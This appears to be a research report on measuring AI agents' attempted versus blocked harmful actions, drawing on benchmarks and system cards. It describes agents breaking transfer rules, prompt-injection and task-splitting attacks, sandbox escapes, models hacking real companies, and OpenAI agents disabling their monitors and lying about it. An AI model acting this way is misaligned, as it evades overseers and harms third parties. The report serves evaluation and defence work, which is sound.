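Chance can also change an individual answer. In ten conditions, ECSO did nothing because the requests had no image, so Zhang and colleagues had in effect run the same requests twice. The delivered rate differed by at most 7 points between the two runs, but the verdict changed on as many as 28 of the 100 requests. Some of the changes came from the model and some from the grader. Testers therefore need to know how many changes would occur without a guardrail before attributing individual changes to it.

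### When a provider's filter counts as a refusal

Zhang and colleagues could switch their guardrails off because they ran the downloadable models themselves. Many researchers instead test commercial models over the internet, where the provider may run its own filter in front of the model, so a "no guardrail" run means only that the researchers added no guardrail of their own.

Providers' blocks can be hard to recognise because each company reports them differently. In the tests for *DEPUTYBENCH*, Anthropic's service returned an empty response with the label "refusal", OpenAI's returned an error, and Google's Gemini returned a sentence saying its filters had blocked the request. A program that searches for refusal phrases might count Gemini's sentence as a refusal, miss OpenAI's error and treat Anthropic's empty response as missing data.

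*Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) could have counted filter blocks as model refusals. Mittal tested four models through Microsoft's Azure service and classified any response shorter than 30 characters as a refusal, so a filter that returned an empty or very short response would raise a model's measured refusal rate. For OpenAI's o4-mini, that rate was 100% on harmless prompts that only seem toxic. The model might be extremely cautious, but readers would need a separate count of filter blocks to be sure.

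The merging matters more when the filter blocks more runs. In *DEPUTYBENCH*, filters ended 10 of 13,500 runs, and removing those runs changed no model's safety rank. *DEPUTYBENCH* also counted all 10 as runs in which the agent noticed a suspicious request, although in nine of them the filter had stopped the agent's first call to the model, before the agent could do anything. Ten runs barely affect a total of 6,163, but the same rule would give agents a lot of undeserved credit if blocks were common.

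*Harm or Humor* (2026), a benchmark on harmful jokes, separates provider blocks from model refusals in its analysis but records every blocked or empty response as a "harmful" label to keep the difficult examples in the test. A model therefore gets credit for recognising a harmful joke when the filter blocks it. Fewer than 1% of responses were blocked or empty, so this barely changed the published scores.

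Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) excluded filter blocks from the refusals they analyzed in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*. They studied how 16 models word their refusals, and a filter's error message contains none of the model's wording. Of 3,200 responses, 21% complied at least partly, 77% did not comply, and 2% were filter errors. Counting the errors as refusals would have raised the non-compliance rate from 77% to 79%.

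The choice mattered more in *BioDisclose* (Zhu, Liu and Gu, 2026), which gave each of five commercial systems 480 prompts designed to draw out dangerous biomedical information. OpenAI's filter blocked 93 of the prompts to GPT-5.6-Sol, or 19.4%. The system answered 103 prompts with detailed technical information, such as materials or partial procedures. That is 21.5% of all 480, or 26.6% of the 387 that got past the filter. *BioDisclose* reports both rates, with the first as the main result because it describes the system that customers use.

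Neither rate measures how the model would behave without the filter. Without it, the model's rate would be 21.5% if it withheld detailed information on all 93 blocked prompts, and 40.8% (196 of 480) if it gave detailed information on all of them. The latter is higher than the 36.7% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 26.6% figure would be right only if the model gave detailed information as often on the blocked prompts as on the others. That seems unlikely, since the filter presumably blocked the prompts that looked most dangerous.

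In the published counts, GPT-5.6-Sol disclosed no relevant technical information on 353 prompts. The filter accounted for 93 of these (26%), and the model refused or safely redirected the other 260. Calling all 353 "refusals" would overstate how often the model itself declined.

When Zhang and colleagues sent Claude Sonnet 4.6 one kind of disguised request, Anthropic's filter left 82–93% of the responses empty. The scoring software counted the empty responses as refusals, and the delivered rate was 0% before the researchers added any defence. No defence could have lowered that rate, so they left these results out of their comparison of defences.

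## What do AI agents attempt that gets blocked?

An AI agent acts through tool calls, and software can record each call before it runs. If an agent tries to send $2,000 through a bank's system, the log can include the amount, the recipient and the time, whether or not the transfer goes through. Harmful text is harder to count than transfers over a fixed limit, because someone has to judge whether text is harmful.

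Attempts also matter more when a model can act, because a deletion that gets past the guardrail takes effect immediately, whereas dangerous advice does damage only if a person follows it.

### A simulated bank with a $1,000 limit

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) counted agents' attempts in a simulated bank. The bank's rules capped each transfer at $1,000 and forbade splitting a larger sum to get around the cap. The prompts were ordinary requests, such as moving $2,000 to another account as an internal correction, and no attacker was involved.

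The study ran 250 prompts in three conditions on two models, for a total of 1,500 scenarios. In one condition, the model could only reply in text. In the other two, it had a working transfer tool, and the bank blocked prohibited transfers in one and recorded them but let them through in the other. The models were Llama 3.1 70B, from 2024, and Mistral 7B, from 2023, both of which anyone can download.

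In text, Llama never proposed breaking the rules. Mistral did so in 18% of responses to two kinds of prompt and 2% of responses to a third. With the transfer tool, both models broke the rules far more often. The table gives the share of runs in which a model attempted or completed a prohibited transfer:

| Kind of request | Llama 3.1 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 63% | 0% |
| Transfer described as an internal adjustment | 85% | 76% |
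| Arithmetic needed before the transfer | 82% | 57% |
| Claimed administrator's override | 44% | 26% |
| Emergency | 12% | 18% |

Yu and colleagues report that, on the arithmetic prompts, Llama attempted a prohibited transfer in 82% of runs when the bank blocked such transfers, and completed one in 41% of runs when the bank allowed them. They conclude that enforcement suppressed nearly half of the model's unsafe intentions.

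That conclusion does not follow, because the 41% comes from the condition in which the bank blocked nothing, so the delivered rate equals the attempt rate. Llama also received the same prompts in both conditions, with output randomness switched off, so it should have attempted about the same number of transfers in each. Enforcement cannot explain why it completed only half as many.

A simpler explanation is that the 41% rate may include runs in which the bank blocked every transfer. The paper gives 50 runs for each kind of request in each condition, but 100 for this comparison, which is the total for the two tool conditions. A rate of 41% is possible with 100 runs but not with 50, since it would need 20.5 of them. If Llama completed 41 transfers and the researchers divided by all 100 runs, its rate in the permitting condition was 41 out of 50, or 82%. The model would then have behaved identically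 in both conditions, and the gap would exist only because the bank blocked everything in half of the runs. The paper does not say how the researchers calculated the figure, so this is a guess, but it fits both the numbers and the design.

*APort Vault*, the earlier test of money transfers, avoided the problem by counting the requested transfers both with and without its check.

The blocking condition is still informative by itself. Llama attempted a prohibited transfer in 82% of those runs, and the simulated bank blocked every attempt, so the account balances alone would have shown no prohibited transfers. The contrast between text and action also holds, at least for Llama, which declined every request in text but attempted most of the same transfers once it had a tool. The percentages are weak evidence about current agents, because both models are old, the bank was the only setting, and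 the researchers wrote most of the prompts to put the models under stress.

### Attempts that fail without a guardrail

An agent can also fail because it is not good enough at the task. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) measured this in computer-use agents, which look at a screen and operate the mouse and keyboard. The researchers built copies of a forum, a chat service and a file-sharing site, and planted malicious instructions in posts, messages and files that an agent would read while doing an ordinary job. An agent that followed the instructions might delete a system file or send a private document to the attacker.

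They scored each of 864 test cases in two ways. A script checked whether the attack had taken effect on the computer, and an AI grader read the record of the agent's actions to decide whether it had tried. The average results for four of the set-ups were:

| Agent | Attempted the attack | Completed it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 66.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use version | 64.4% | 42.9% |
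| Operator, user approves everything | 47.8% | 30.9% |
| Operator, checks active | 14.1% | 7.6% |

Only the last row includes working guardrails. Operator, an OpenAI agent, could warn the user about suspicious instructions and ask for approval before important actions. In the second-to-last row, the researchers simulated an inattentive user who approved everything.

In the first three rows, most of the difference between the columns comes from agents that tried and failed. The clearest case is data theft, which takes several steps. No agent stole data through the forum or the file-sharing site, so the delivered rate for both was zero, but GPT-4o tried in 88% of the forum cases and 73% of the file-sharing cases. A more capable agent with the same tendencies would have succeeded in some of these cases.

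Operator's checks reduced attempts as well as completed attacks, probably because a warning often stopped the run when the agent encountered the planted text, before the agent acted on it. If so, these cases resemble blocked requests, and an attempt rate measured with the checks on understates how often the agent would have followed the attacker's instructions.

Liao and colleagues also ran 50 of the most successful attacks from start to finish, with newer models included, and sorted the outcomes by hand:

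| Agent | A check stopped the run | Never reached the planted text | Ignored or recognised it | Tried and failed | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, checks active | 33 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Operator, user approves everything | 0 | 11 | 16 | 2 | 21 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 | 15 | 3 | 7 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0 | 11 | 9 | 6 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (46 tasks) | 0 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 38 |
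| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 |

Half of the attacks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded, as did half of those on Claude Opus 4.6, but the rest failed for different reasons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet avoided harm mainly by failing to reach the planted text or failing to complete the attack. Opus 4.6 always found the text, recognised it as malicious half the time, and completed every attack it began. Opus 4.5, which came between them, was more competent than 3.7 Sonnet but not much more suspicious, so users lost the protection that the older model's incompetence had given them, and 83% of attacks succeeded.

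Of the 33 runs that Operator's checks stopped, 30 ended with a warning about suspicious instructions and three with a request to approve an action that was part of the attack. The three requests are clearly interceptions, but a warning is one only if the agent had already begun to comply.

Some attempts fail because an account is empty, a file does not exist, or the computer has no internet connection. In these cases no guardrail judged the action, and the log may contain only an error message. These barriers can disappear without anyone deciding to remove them, as happened in the four incidents covered by Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). An outside partner had built hacking exercises in which Claude models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a configuration mistake, the models did have internet access, and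 they broke into real companies' systems.

Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that also had internet access, where the company later found the fourth incident. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of an internet connection, used Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged, and found no other cases as serious. If the connection had been off, as everyone believed, the same commands would have reached no real systems, and there would have been little reason to look for them.

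### Weakening the barrier to count attempts

Many agents run in a sandbox, an isolated environment. A secure sandbox gives testers little evidence of what an agent would do if it found a way out, because an agent that sees no exit may never try to leave. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic deliberately weakens the sandbox. The agent gets a routine software task, and something outside the sandbox, such as a password or a file, would help it finish, but its instructions include no permission to leave.

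The test uses 26 weakened sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios. A second, hardened sandbox surrounds each weak one, so an agent that escapes still cannot touch a real system, according to 杨 (2026) in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, a Chinese news report on the test. The models ran without the guardrails that come with Anthropic's products.

Siren separately measures how often a model reaches outside its sandbox, how often it uses what is there, and how often that use is "misaligned", meaning that no reasonable reading of the task would allow it. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newest models, Claude Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 series, reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but their rate of misaligned use was only 0.6% to 1.6%. That rate was 25.8% for Mythos 5 and 12.7% for Mythos 5.1.

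In a separate Anthropic escape test with more than 1,800 scenarios, Mythos 5 used outside material in 39% of scenarios, Sonnet 5.5 in 5.1%, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. These figures exclude agents that looked outside and took nothing, so Mythos 5.2 probably leaves a weak sandbox far more often than 3.1% of the time.

Whether looking outside the sandbox counts as an attempt depends on the rule the sandbox enforces. If the sandbox exists to protect passwords, an agent that lists the files outside and then goes back to work has done nothing very bad. If the sandbox exists to keep the agent off the internet, a single connection is a violation.

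The scenarios are also less varied than their number suggests, because about 65 of them share each sandbox in Siren. If results within a sandbox were correlated at just 0.1, Kaur's correction would reduce 1,700 scenarios to the equivalent of about 230 independent ones. A difference like the one between 25.8% and 1.6% would still show clearly, but the ranking of models a percentage point apart might not be reliable.

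As Anthropic warns, these rates do not estimate how often agents escape in ordinary use, because the scenarios are built to be tempting and most real sandboxes do not have a known hole that leads to a password. The attempts are still useful for testing guardrails. Anthropic used Siren to tune auto mode, the permission check in Claude Code, on actions that its own models had tried.

### What monitoring of real work finds

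Developers can also look for attempts in their agents' everyday work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that certain unwanted behaviours occurred in under 0.01% of monitored completions and were aimed at finishing the user's task.

A completion is one stretch of output from the model. An agent produces one each time it decides what to do next, so a long task can contain hundreds. If each completion has a probability p of containing the behaviour, and the completions are independent, the chance that a task with n completions contains it at least once is:

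1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 0.01% and 200 completions in a task, the rate per task is about 2%. With 1,000 completions it is almost 10%. Real completions are not independent, because an agent that meets an obstacle may try several bad ideas in a row. If the behaviour came in bursts of ten, the rate for 200 completions would be about 0.2%. None of these figures is an estimate for Mythos 5.1, because the published rate is an upper limit and the task lengths here are invented. A rate per completion can be slightly or far smaller than the rate per task, and converting one into the other requires the length of the tasks and the amount of clustering.

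The same caution applies to comparing the 0.01% monitoring rate with the sandbox results. The sandbox rate is measured per scenario, and every scenario contains a temptation, while the monitoring rate is measured per completion, and most completions contain none. A model could behave the same way in both settings and still have a 10% rate in the sandbox and a 0.01% rate in monitoring.

A monitoring rate also depends on what share of cases the monitor detects. If it detects only half, the true rate is twice the published one. A monitor that checks the record afterwards finds both actions that took effect and actions that another guardrail stopped. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) separates this kind of monitoring from "blocking interventions" such as sandboxes and classifiers. A single rate for "behaviours" can combine harm that happened with harm that a guardrail prevented, which have opposite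 implications for how well the guardrails work.

### When the agent weakens its own monitor

In two incidents at OpenAI in October 2026, the model and the guardrails were not separate, although the formula d = a × m treats them as if they were.

*OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) reports on two agents doing routine engineering work inside OpenAI. Each took an ordinary instruction as permission to weaken the system that watches for misbehaviour. One had been told not to post messages while it searched a workplace chat, and ended up silencing the monitor's alerts, so the monitor kept recording but nobody received its warnings. The other removed the monitor from software it was moving, then denied it when the user asked. No automatic system stopped either run.

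OpenAI also found several cases in which an agent that was itself being monitored had started a new piece of software with monitoring switched off for that software.

A miss rate measured beforehand would not have applied in these cases, because the testers would have measured it with the monitor running. Once an agent has removed a monitor, the log of later attempts is empty, just as it would be for a well-behaved agent. Evaluators can avoid being misled by treating any change to a guardrail as an attempt in its own right and recording it where the agent cannot alter the record. OpenAI has moved in this direction by changing the automatic reviewer that checks its internal coding agents so that it looks specifically for attempts to disable monitoring and blocks them.

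### What does an attempt reveal about the model?

An attempt rate sometimes reflects the model's disposition, meaning how it tends to behave across many situations. In that case, a model that attempts prohibited actions in one setting will presumably attempt them in others. But an agent can also attempt something harmful because it has misunderstood what it is allowed to do.

The Siren results suggest that misunderstanding is common. According to Faisal, removing the deadlines and the warnings about the cost of failure changed how often models reached outside the sandbox by at most 6 percentage points. Removing text that gave the model broad authority over its machine, or that told it to search thoroughly, cut the rate by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models. Naming the sandbox and listing six plain rules about its limits made every model 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside. When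 Anthropic combined the rules with a tool for reporting weaknesses and with auto mode, the models reached outside in at most 3.7% of scenarios.

The same model can have a high or low attempt rate depending on a few sentences in its instructions. Developers can therefore reduce attempts by writing better instructions. This also makes models harder to compare, since an attempt rate describes a model together with the instructions it received. Attempts that result from vague instructions can still do harm. Users often write vague instructions, and deleting a company's files does the same damage even if the agent interpreted its instructions as permission.

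According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), OpenAI had not determined whether the agents in its own incidents were following instructions too zealously or had a tendency to evade monitoring. It plans to test this by comparing matched pairs of situations, rerunning the agents from the same point to see how often they make the same choice, and examining the models' internal activity. The false denial is the hardest part to explain as a misread instruction, although an agent can also misreport its work by mistake.

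An agent's behavior after a block is often better evidence of its intent than the first attempt. An agent that has been refused a transfer knows that the rule applies, so if it looks for another way to send the same money, it is less likely to have misunderstood. But a second attempt can also be innocent. Claude Code's denial message includes an instruction to look for a safer path, so an agent that then tries a narrower action is following instructions. A count that includes every retry will make a persistent but obedient agent look worse than one that tries something dangerous once and succeeds.

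Yu and colleagues describe an agent that split a $2,000 transfer into two of $1,000, which the bank's rules explicitly forbade. The agent was clearly working around a limit, but this happened in the condition where the bank allowed violations. No block had occurred, so the example is not evidence of how the model reacts to one. Yu and colleagues mention several such cases but don't give a count.

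A model may also behave differently because it suspects a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, though considering the possibility need not change what a model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, LessWrong, 2026) cites a more relevant figure from Anthropic's own system card. In 43% of audit transcripts, the model's internal activity linked an awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made. The figures for Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 were 36% and 35%.

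A model that thinks it is being graded may avoid actions it would take in ordinary use, which would make the measured attempt rate too low. The rate could also be too high, because a model may be more willing to do something drastic if it thinks nothing around it is real. In the hacking exercises that reached real companies, the models had been told they were in a simulation, so their attempts are weak evidence that they are willing to attack real targets.

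This matters for the apparent improvement from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs of a hacking exercise at the UK institute, Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. Internet access was deliberately on for these runs, and Anthropic's cybersecurity guardrails were off. Anthropic and the institute agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether newer models did better because of better training or because they were more aware of being evaluated.

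The fall from 39% to 3.1% in the escape test is too large to be noise, but the test alone cannot separate those two causes. Cheema complains that Anthropic does not estimate the size or direction of the effect for Mythos 5.2. Monitoring real work helps because there is no test for the model to suspect, but serious attempts are rare there and the monitor may miss them.

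## What do developers' system cards disclose?

Most of what the public knows about a model's attempts comes from its system card. Developers disclose different things in these cards. The configuration can also change between tests within a single card, so readers have to check which version of the system each number describes.

### What developers reported in early 2025

In March 2025, Bowen and colleagues reviewed what six developers had published about dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological or chemical weapons. They looked for results from before and after safety mitigations:

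| Developer | Models | Results before mitigation | Results after mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1 | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 and 3.5 | Yes | No |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 | No | Yes |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Alibaba | Qwen 2 | No | A brief check |
| DeepSeek | V3 | No | No |

OpenAI gave specific scores for both versions. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version but did not make clear how often it still refused, and reported only whether the results crossed certain thresholds. Google wrote that Gemini 1.5 refused more often than earlier models but gave no refusal rates. Meta summed up its weapons tests in one sentence that did not make clear which version it had tested. Alibaba measured how often Qwen 2 complied with requests about crime, fraud, pornography and privacy. DeepSeek's card had no safety evaluation.

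Bowen and colleagues count both safety training and external filters as mitigations, so a "yes" in both columns does not show the effect of guardrails alone. The survey covers only models from 2024, so it is not evidence of what Google, Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek publish about their current models.

OpenAI's September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra, which covers all three configurations, comes closer to separating attempt rates from miss rates. Its everyday safety and jailbreak scores resemble attempt rates because they come from the model without guardrails. However, readers cannot calculate a miss rate from SecureBio's merged score with the guardrails on.

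### One model released under two names

Since June 2026, Anthropic has released its most capable model in two forms with identical weights. Fable is available to everyone and has extra guardrails for biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser guardrails in those fields and is available only to organisations and individuals that Anthropic has vetted. A second pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, followed in September.

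In November, Anthropic announced a third pair of models, which it again described as differing only in their guardrails (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026) describes the pair the same way in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the system card.

In principle, the pairs make guardrails easy to evaluate, because any difference beyond chance between Fable's and Mythos's scores on the same test must come from the guardrails. This only works if each name always refers to the same configuration, but the 5.1 card uses the names inconsistently.

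For each test in that card, Anthropic chose the configuration that suited the question. It generally used Mythos 5.1 to show what the underlying model can do and Fable 5.1 to show what the public gets. Each section of the card states which one it covers, but "Mythos 5.1" has several meanings:

| Where the name appears | What "Mythos 5.1" refers to |
|---|---|
| The product | The model with looser guardrails, for vetted customers |
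| Tests of hacking ability | The model with all safeguards off |
| Tests of harmful requests | The model without a system prompt or production guardrails |
| Audit of the whole system | The model with every classifier on except those for cybersecurity |

The tables of harmful requests add to the confusion by using the name Fable 5.1 for results obtained without a system prompt, which the section's own rule assigns to Mythos 5.1. The numbers are still correct, but if someone copies one with only the model's name, readers can't tell which configuration produced it.

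Testers can also get the configuration wrong. Gray Swan, a security company that tests models for Anthropic, found that some results in earlier cards were mislabeled. Anthropic had changed a default setting, so runs marked "without thinking" had allowed the model to reason before answering. The 5.1 card has the corrected figures.

### Harmful requests without production guardrails

Anthropic ran its standard tests of harmful requests without the classifiers and monitoring it uses in its products. It tested each model through the API (the connection programmers use) with no system prompt, and separately with the system prompt from claude.ai, its consumer app.

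The tests covered 16 policy areas in seven languages. Anthropic published the share of responses that did not facilitate harm. Subtracting those figures from 100 gives the share that did:

| Model | API, no system prompt | With the claude.ai system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% |
| Mythos 5 | 2.91% | Not offered on claude.ai |

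These are attempt rates, because a system prompt can influence what the model writes but cannot block it. The system prompt cut Fable 5.1's rate to about an eleventh of what it was. Fable 5.1 gave harmful responses more often than Opus 5 without the prompt, but less often with it. The prompt also raised Fable 5.1's refusal rate for harmless requests on sensitive subjects from zero to 0.34%.

The attempts varied in seriousness. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs. In one case, Fable 5.1 declined to give an injection dose but described in detail how to make an injection safer. Anthropic's graders deliberately counted responses like this as harmful, even when the model was discouraging drug use.

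The system prompt made a larger difference in long conversations, where a simulated user slowly steered the model towards harm. In conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately throughout in 60% of cases without the prompt and 94% with it. In conversations about child safety, the figures were 84% and 100%. The suicide and self-harm figures have margins of error of 14 and 7 points, but the difference between them is too large to be due to chance.

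The card has no matching figures for the production guardrails. Anthropic writes that they "similarly helped" with the model's weaker areas in long conversations, but doesn't say by how much. Readers therefore know how often the model attempted a harmful answer, but not how often the guardrails missed one. If they missed one attempt in ten, a customer using the API without a system prompt would receive harmful answers to about 0.5% of such requests, or about 2.7% if they missed half.

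Anthropic also left out the production guardrails when it tested whether agents would carry out malicious tasks. It gave each model 61 malicious requests, such as writing malware, in Claude Code and ran each request ten times. Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the time, Opus 5 refused 83.6%, and Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 each refused 90.7%. On 61 legitimate security requests, Mythos 5.1 helped 98.4% of the time. In another test, Mythos 5.1 refused 85.7% of 112 harmful tasks on a simulated computer.

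Anthropic used the same approach for Claude Opus 5.5, released later in September. Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 helped most often with legitimate security tasks and refused malicious ones least often. The result does not show how often the production guardrails would have stopped the malicious requests that Opus 5.5 accepted.

For one risk, Anthropic asked helpful-only versions of its models to run a simulated covert influence campaign on social media, either to discourage people from voting or to inflame social divisions. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 on the two scenarios, while the helpful-only version of Mythos 5 scored 24 and 23.5. The fully trained models refused to take part.

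### What the cybersecurity guardrails catch

Fable 5.1's cybersecurity guardrail has two stages. A probe that reads the model's internal activity screens all traffic and sends anything that seems related to cybersecurity to a separate AI classifier. The system then uses both results to decide whether to block the conversation. On most products, a block reroutes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic calls a fallback.

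Anthropic measured Mythos 5.1's hacking ability only with all safeguards off. In one test, the model had to turn known crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working attacks. It succeeded in 245 of 250 trials, compared with 221 for Mythos 5 and 131 for Opus 5.

The card has no scores for Fable 5.1 on these tests. Anthropic explains that, as with Fable 5, the classifiers pass these tasks to Opus 4.8, so the results are almost identical to that model's. That is plausible, but it means the card reports measurements for only one of the two configurations. Anthropic had summarised results for both configurations of Opus 4.8 in May 2026. Without safeguards, that model was somewhat better than its predecessor on most cybersecurity tests, and with safeguards it was about the same.

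Anthropic tested the classifiers on examples of harmful exchanges and measured the share they flagged. This share is one minus the miss rate, so it is the closest the card comes to publishing m. Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate" the test, which suggests they missed nothing or almost nothing.

Neither the text nor the caption gives the number of examples, so it is unclear how strong the evidence is. By the rule of three, finding no misses in 100 examples is consistent with a true miss rate of up to 3%, and that limit falls to 0.03% with 10,000 examples. The text also omits the source of the examples, which may resemble the classifiers' training data.

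A second test used real traffic. Anthropic's monitoring probes picked out requests in which users asked for help finding software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic had an AI grader label a sample of them. The sample therefore excludes any request the probes failed to detect. Fable 5.1's guardrail also begins with a probe, so the test may leave out the requests that the guardrail is most likely to miss.

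To measure false positives, Anthropic collected cybersecurity sessions from older models and had an AI grader pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1 blocked far fewer of these than Fable 5 but more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. False positives can also lower scores on ability tests. In the blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software developer paddo (2026) points out that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The cybersecurity guardrails caused the gap, although the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

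Anthropic also tested the guardrail against an attacker that adapts, which the figures on labelled examples do not cover. The attacker was an automated helpful-only model that could make up to 400 calls to Fable 5.1. It was told whenever the guardrail blocked something, and it could return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach. A program then checked whether the attacker had reached its goal, such as encrypting a victim's files. Fable 5.1 resisted the attacker about as well as Fable 5 did. The test measures delivered harm, so it does not separate the guardrail's blocks from the model's refusals.

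Human testers at the company Trajectory Labs also spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1, sending more than 6,500 requests. They did not get a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. In ten sessions, they split a task into pieces that looked defensive or educational, and the guardrails let the pieces through. In four of those sessions, they got a working attack after a weaker model supplied the critical steps.

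Anthropic's policy allows each piece, so the company does not treat these ten sessions as failures of the guardrail. A tester who judged the pieces by their eventual use would count some as misses. The account also does not state how many of the 6,500 requests the guardrails blocked and how many the model refused.

Developers sometimes publish a catch rate for a single attack. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier in Fable 5 blocked a known jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases". The technique had prompted the United States to place export controls on the models. The figure applies only to that technique.

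### Prompt injection, with and without a guardrail

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. Anthropic has published results for these attacks both with and without guardrails since at least February 2026. VentureBeat reported the figures from that month's system card for Claude Opus 4.6. When the agent operated a computer through its screen, attackers had succeeded by their 200th try 78.6% of the time without guardrails and 57.1% of the time with them. In one coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 tries, even without guardrails.

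For the 5.1 card, Anthropic tested coding agents against a stronger attacker. Gray Swan built this automated attacker, called Shade, trained it on 40 coding scenarios, and then ran it on the same scenarios with 200 tries at each. Anthropic calls this highly permissive, since real attackers rarely get to practise on their exact target. The guardrail tested was a set of probes that inspect the agent's tool results before the agent acts on them.

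The full results are below. The last column divides the success rate with probes by the rate without them:

| Model | Thinking | Success rate, no probes | Scenarios beaten, no probes | Success rate, probes on | Scenarios beaten, probes on | Share of successes remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | On | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 | 23% |
| Fable 5 | On | 86.87% | 40 of 40 | 34.09% | 39 of 40 | 39% |
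| Opus 5 | On | 90.93% | 40 of 40 | 18.21% | 40 of 40 | 20% |
| Opus 5 | Off | 84.94% | 40 of 40 | 17.00% | 40 of 40 | 20% |
| Sonnet 5 | On | 19.47% | 36 of 40 | 15.76% | 35 of 40 | 81% |
| Sonnet 5 | Off | 40.30% | 40 of 40 | 37.51% | 40 of 40 | 93% |

The probes removed about 80% of the successful attacks on Opus 5 but only 7% to 19% of those on Sonnet 5. Anthropic does not explain the difference. The attacks that work on Sonnet 5 may be the ones that the probes detect least reliably, or the probes may work differently on different models. Applying Opus 5's ratio to Sonnet 5 with thinking on would predict a success rate of about 4%, but the measured rate was 16%.

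The ratio is not quite a miss rate, because the probes check what the agent reads, and when they stop an attack early, the agent makes no attempt. To measure m, Anthropic would have to record what the agent would have done with the material the probes flagged.

The probes look much less effective when measured by the number of scenarios the attacker beat. On Opus 5, they stopped four out of five attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, yet the attacker still beat all 40 scenarios at least once. An attacker with an 18% chance per try has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. The scenario count is therefore more relevant than the success rate per try unless a company can detect and ban attackers early.

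Results were better in other settings. When Fable 5.1 operated a computer through its screen, an attacker succeeded in 2 of 2,800 tries, and the probes did not change that rate. In a web browser, 29 of 1,100 attacks succeeded without safeguards, and none succeeded with auto mode on.

Auto mode combines the probes with the classifier that checks an agent's actions. Anthropic argues that an attack would have to defeat both. The browser results give only the combined effect, so readers can't tell how many attacks each layer stopped or whether the two tend to miss the same ones.

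These tests do not measure the probes' false positives. A probe that flagged every web page would have stopped every attack, so the success rates should be reported with the share of ordinary pages that the probes flag.

### When another model gives the answer

In the "no probes" coding results, the cybersecurity and biology classifiers still acted as guardrails. When they fired, an older model, Opus 4.8, took over, so many of the scores labelled Fable 5.1 partly reflect Opus 4.8's performance.

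Anthropic reported how often this happened and which model each successful attack had beaten:

| Test of Fable 5.1, without probes | Share that went to an older model | Successful attacks on the older model | Successful attacks on Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 95% | All | 0 of 369 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | About 64% | All | 0 of 2,826 |
| Computer use | 10% | 1 | 1 |
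| Web browser | 16% | 21 | 8 |
| Gray Swan's public-competition attacks | 23% | 1 of 1,653 | 4 of 5,471 |

The published attack success rate for the stronger coding attacker, 56.87%, combines requests answered by two models and is not the rate for either. Opus 4.8 answered 64% of the requests, and almost 90% of the attacks on those succeeded. No attacks succeeded on the requests that Fable 5.1 answered.

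This does not prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the other attacks. The classifier sent some requests to Opus 4.8, presumably those that looked most like hacking, so the evaluation did not test Fable 5.1 on them. To find out, Anthropic would need to run the same attacks on Fable 5.1 with the cybersecurity classifier off.

paddo claims that every successful break in Anthropic's attack tests ran on the fallback model. That is true of the two coding tests but not of the others. In the test based on Gray Swan's public competitions, the success rates for the two models were almost the same, 0.06% and 0.07%.

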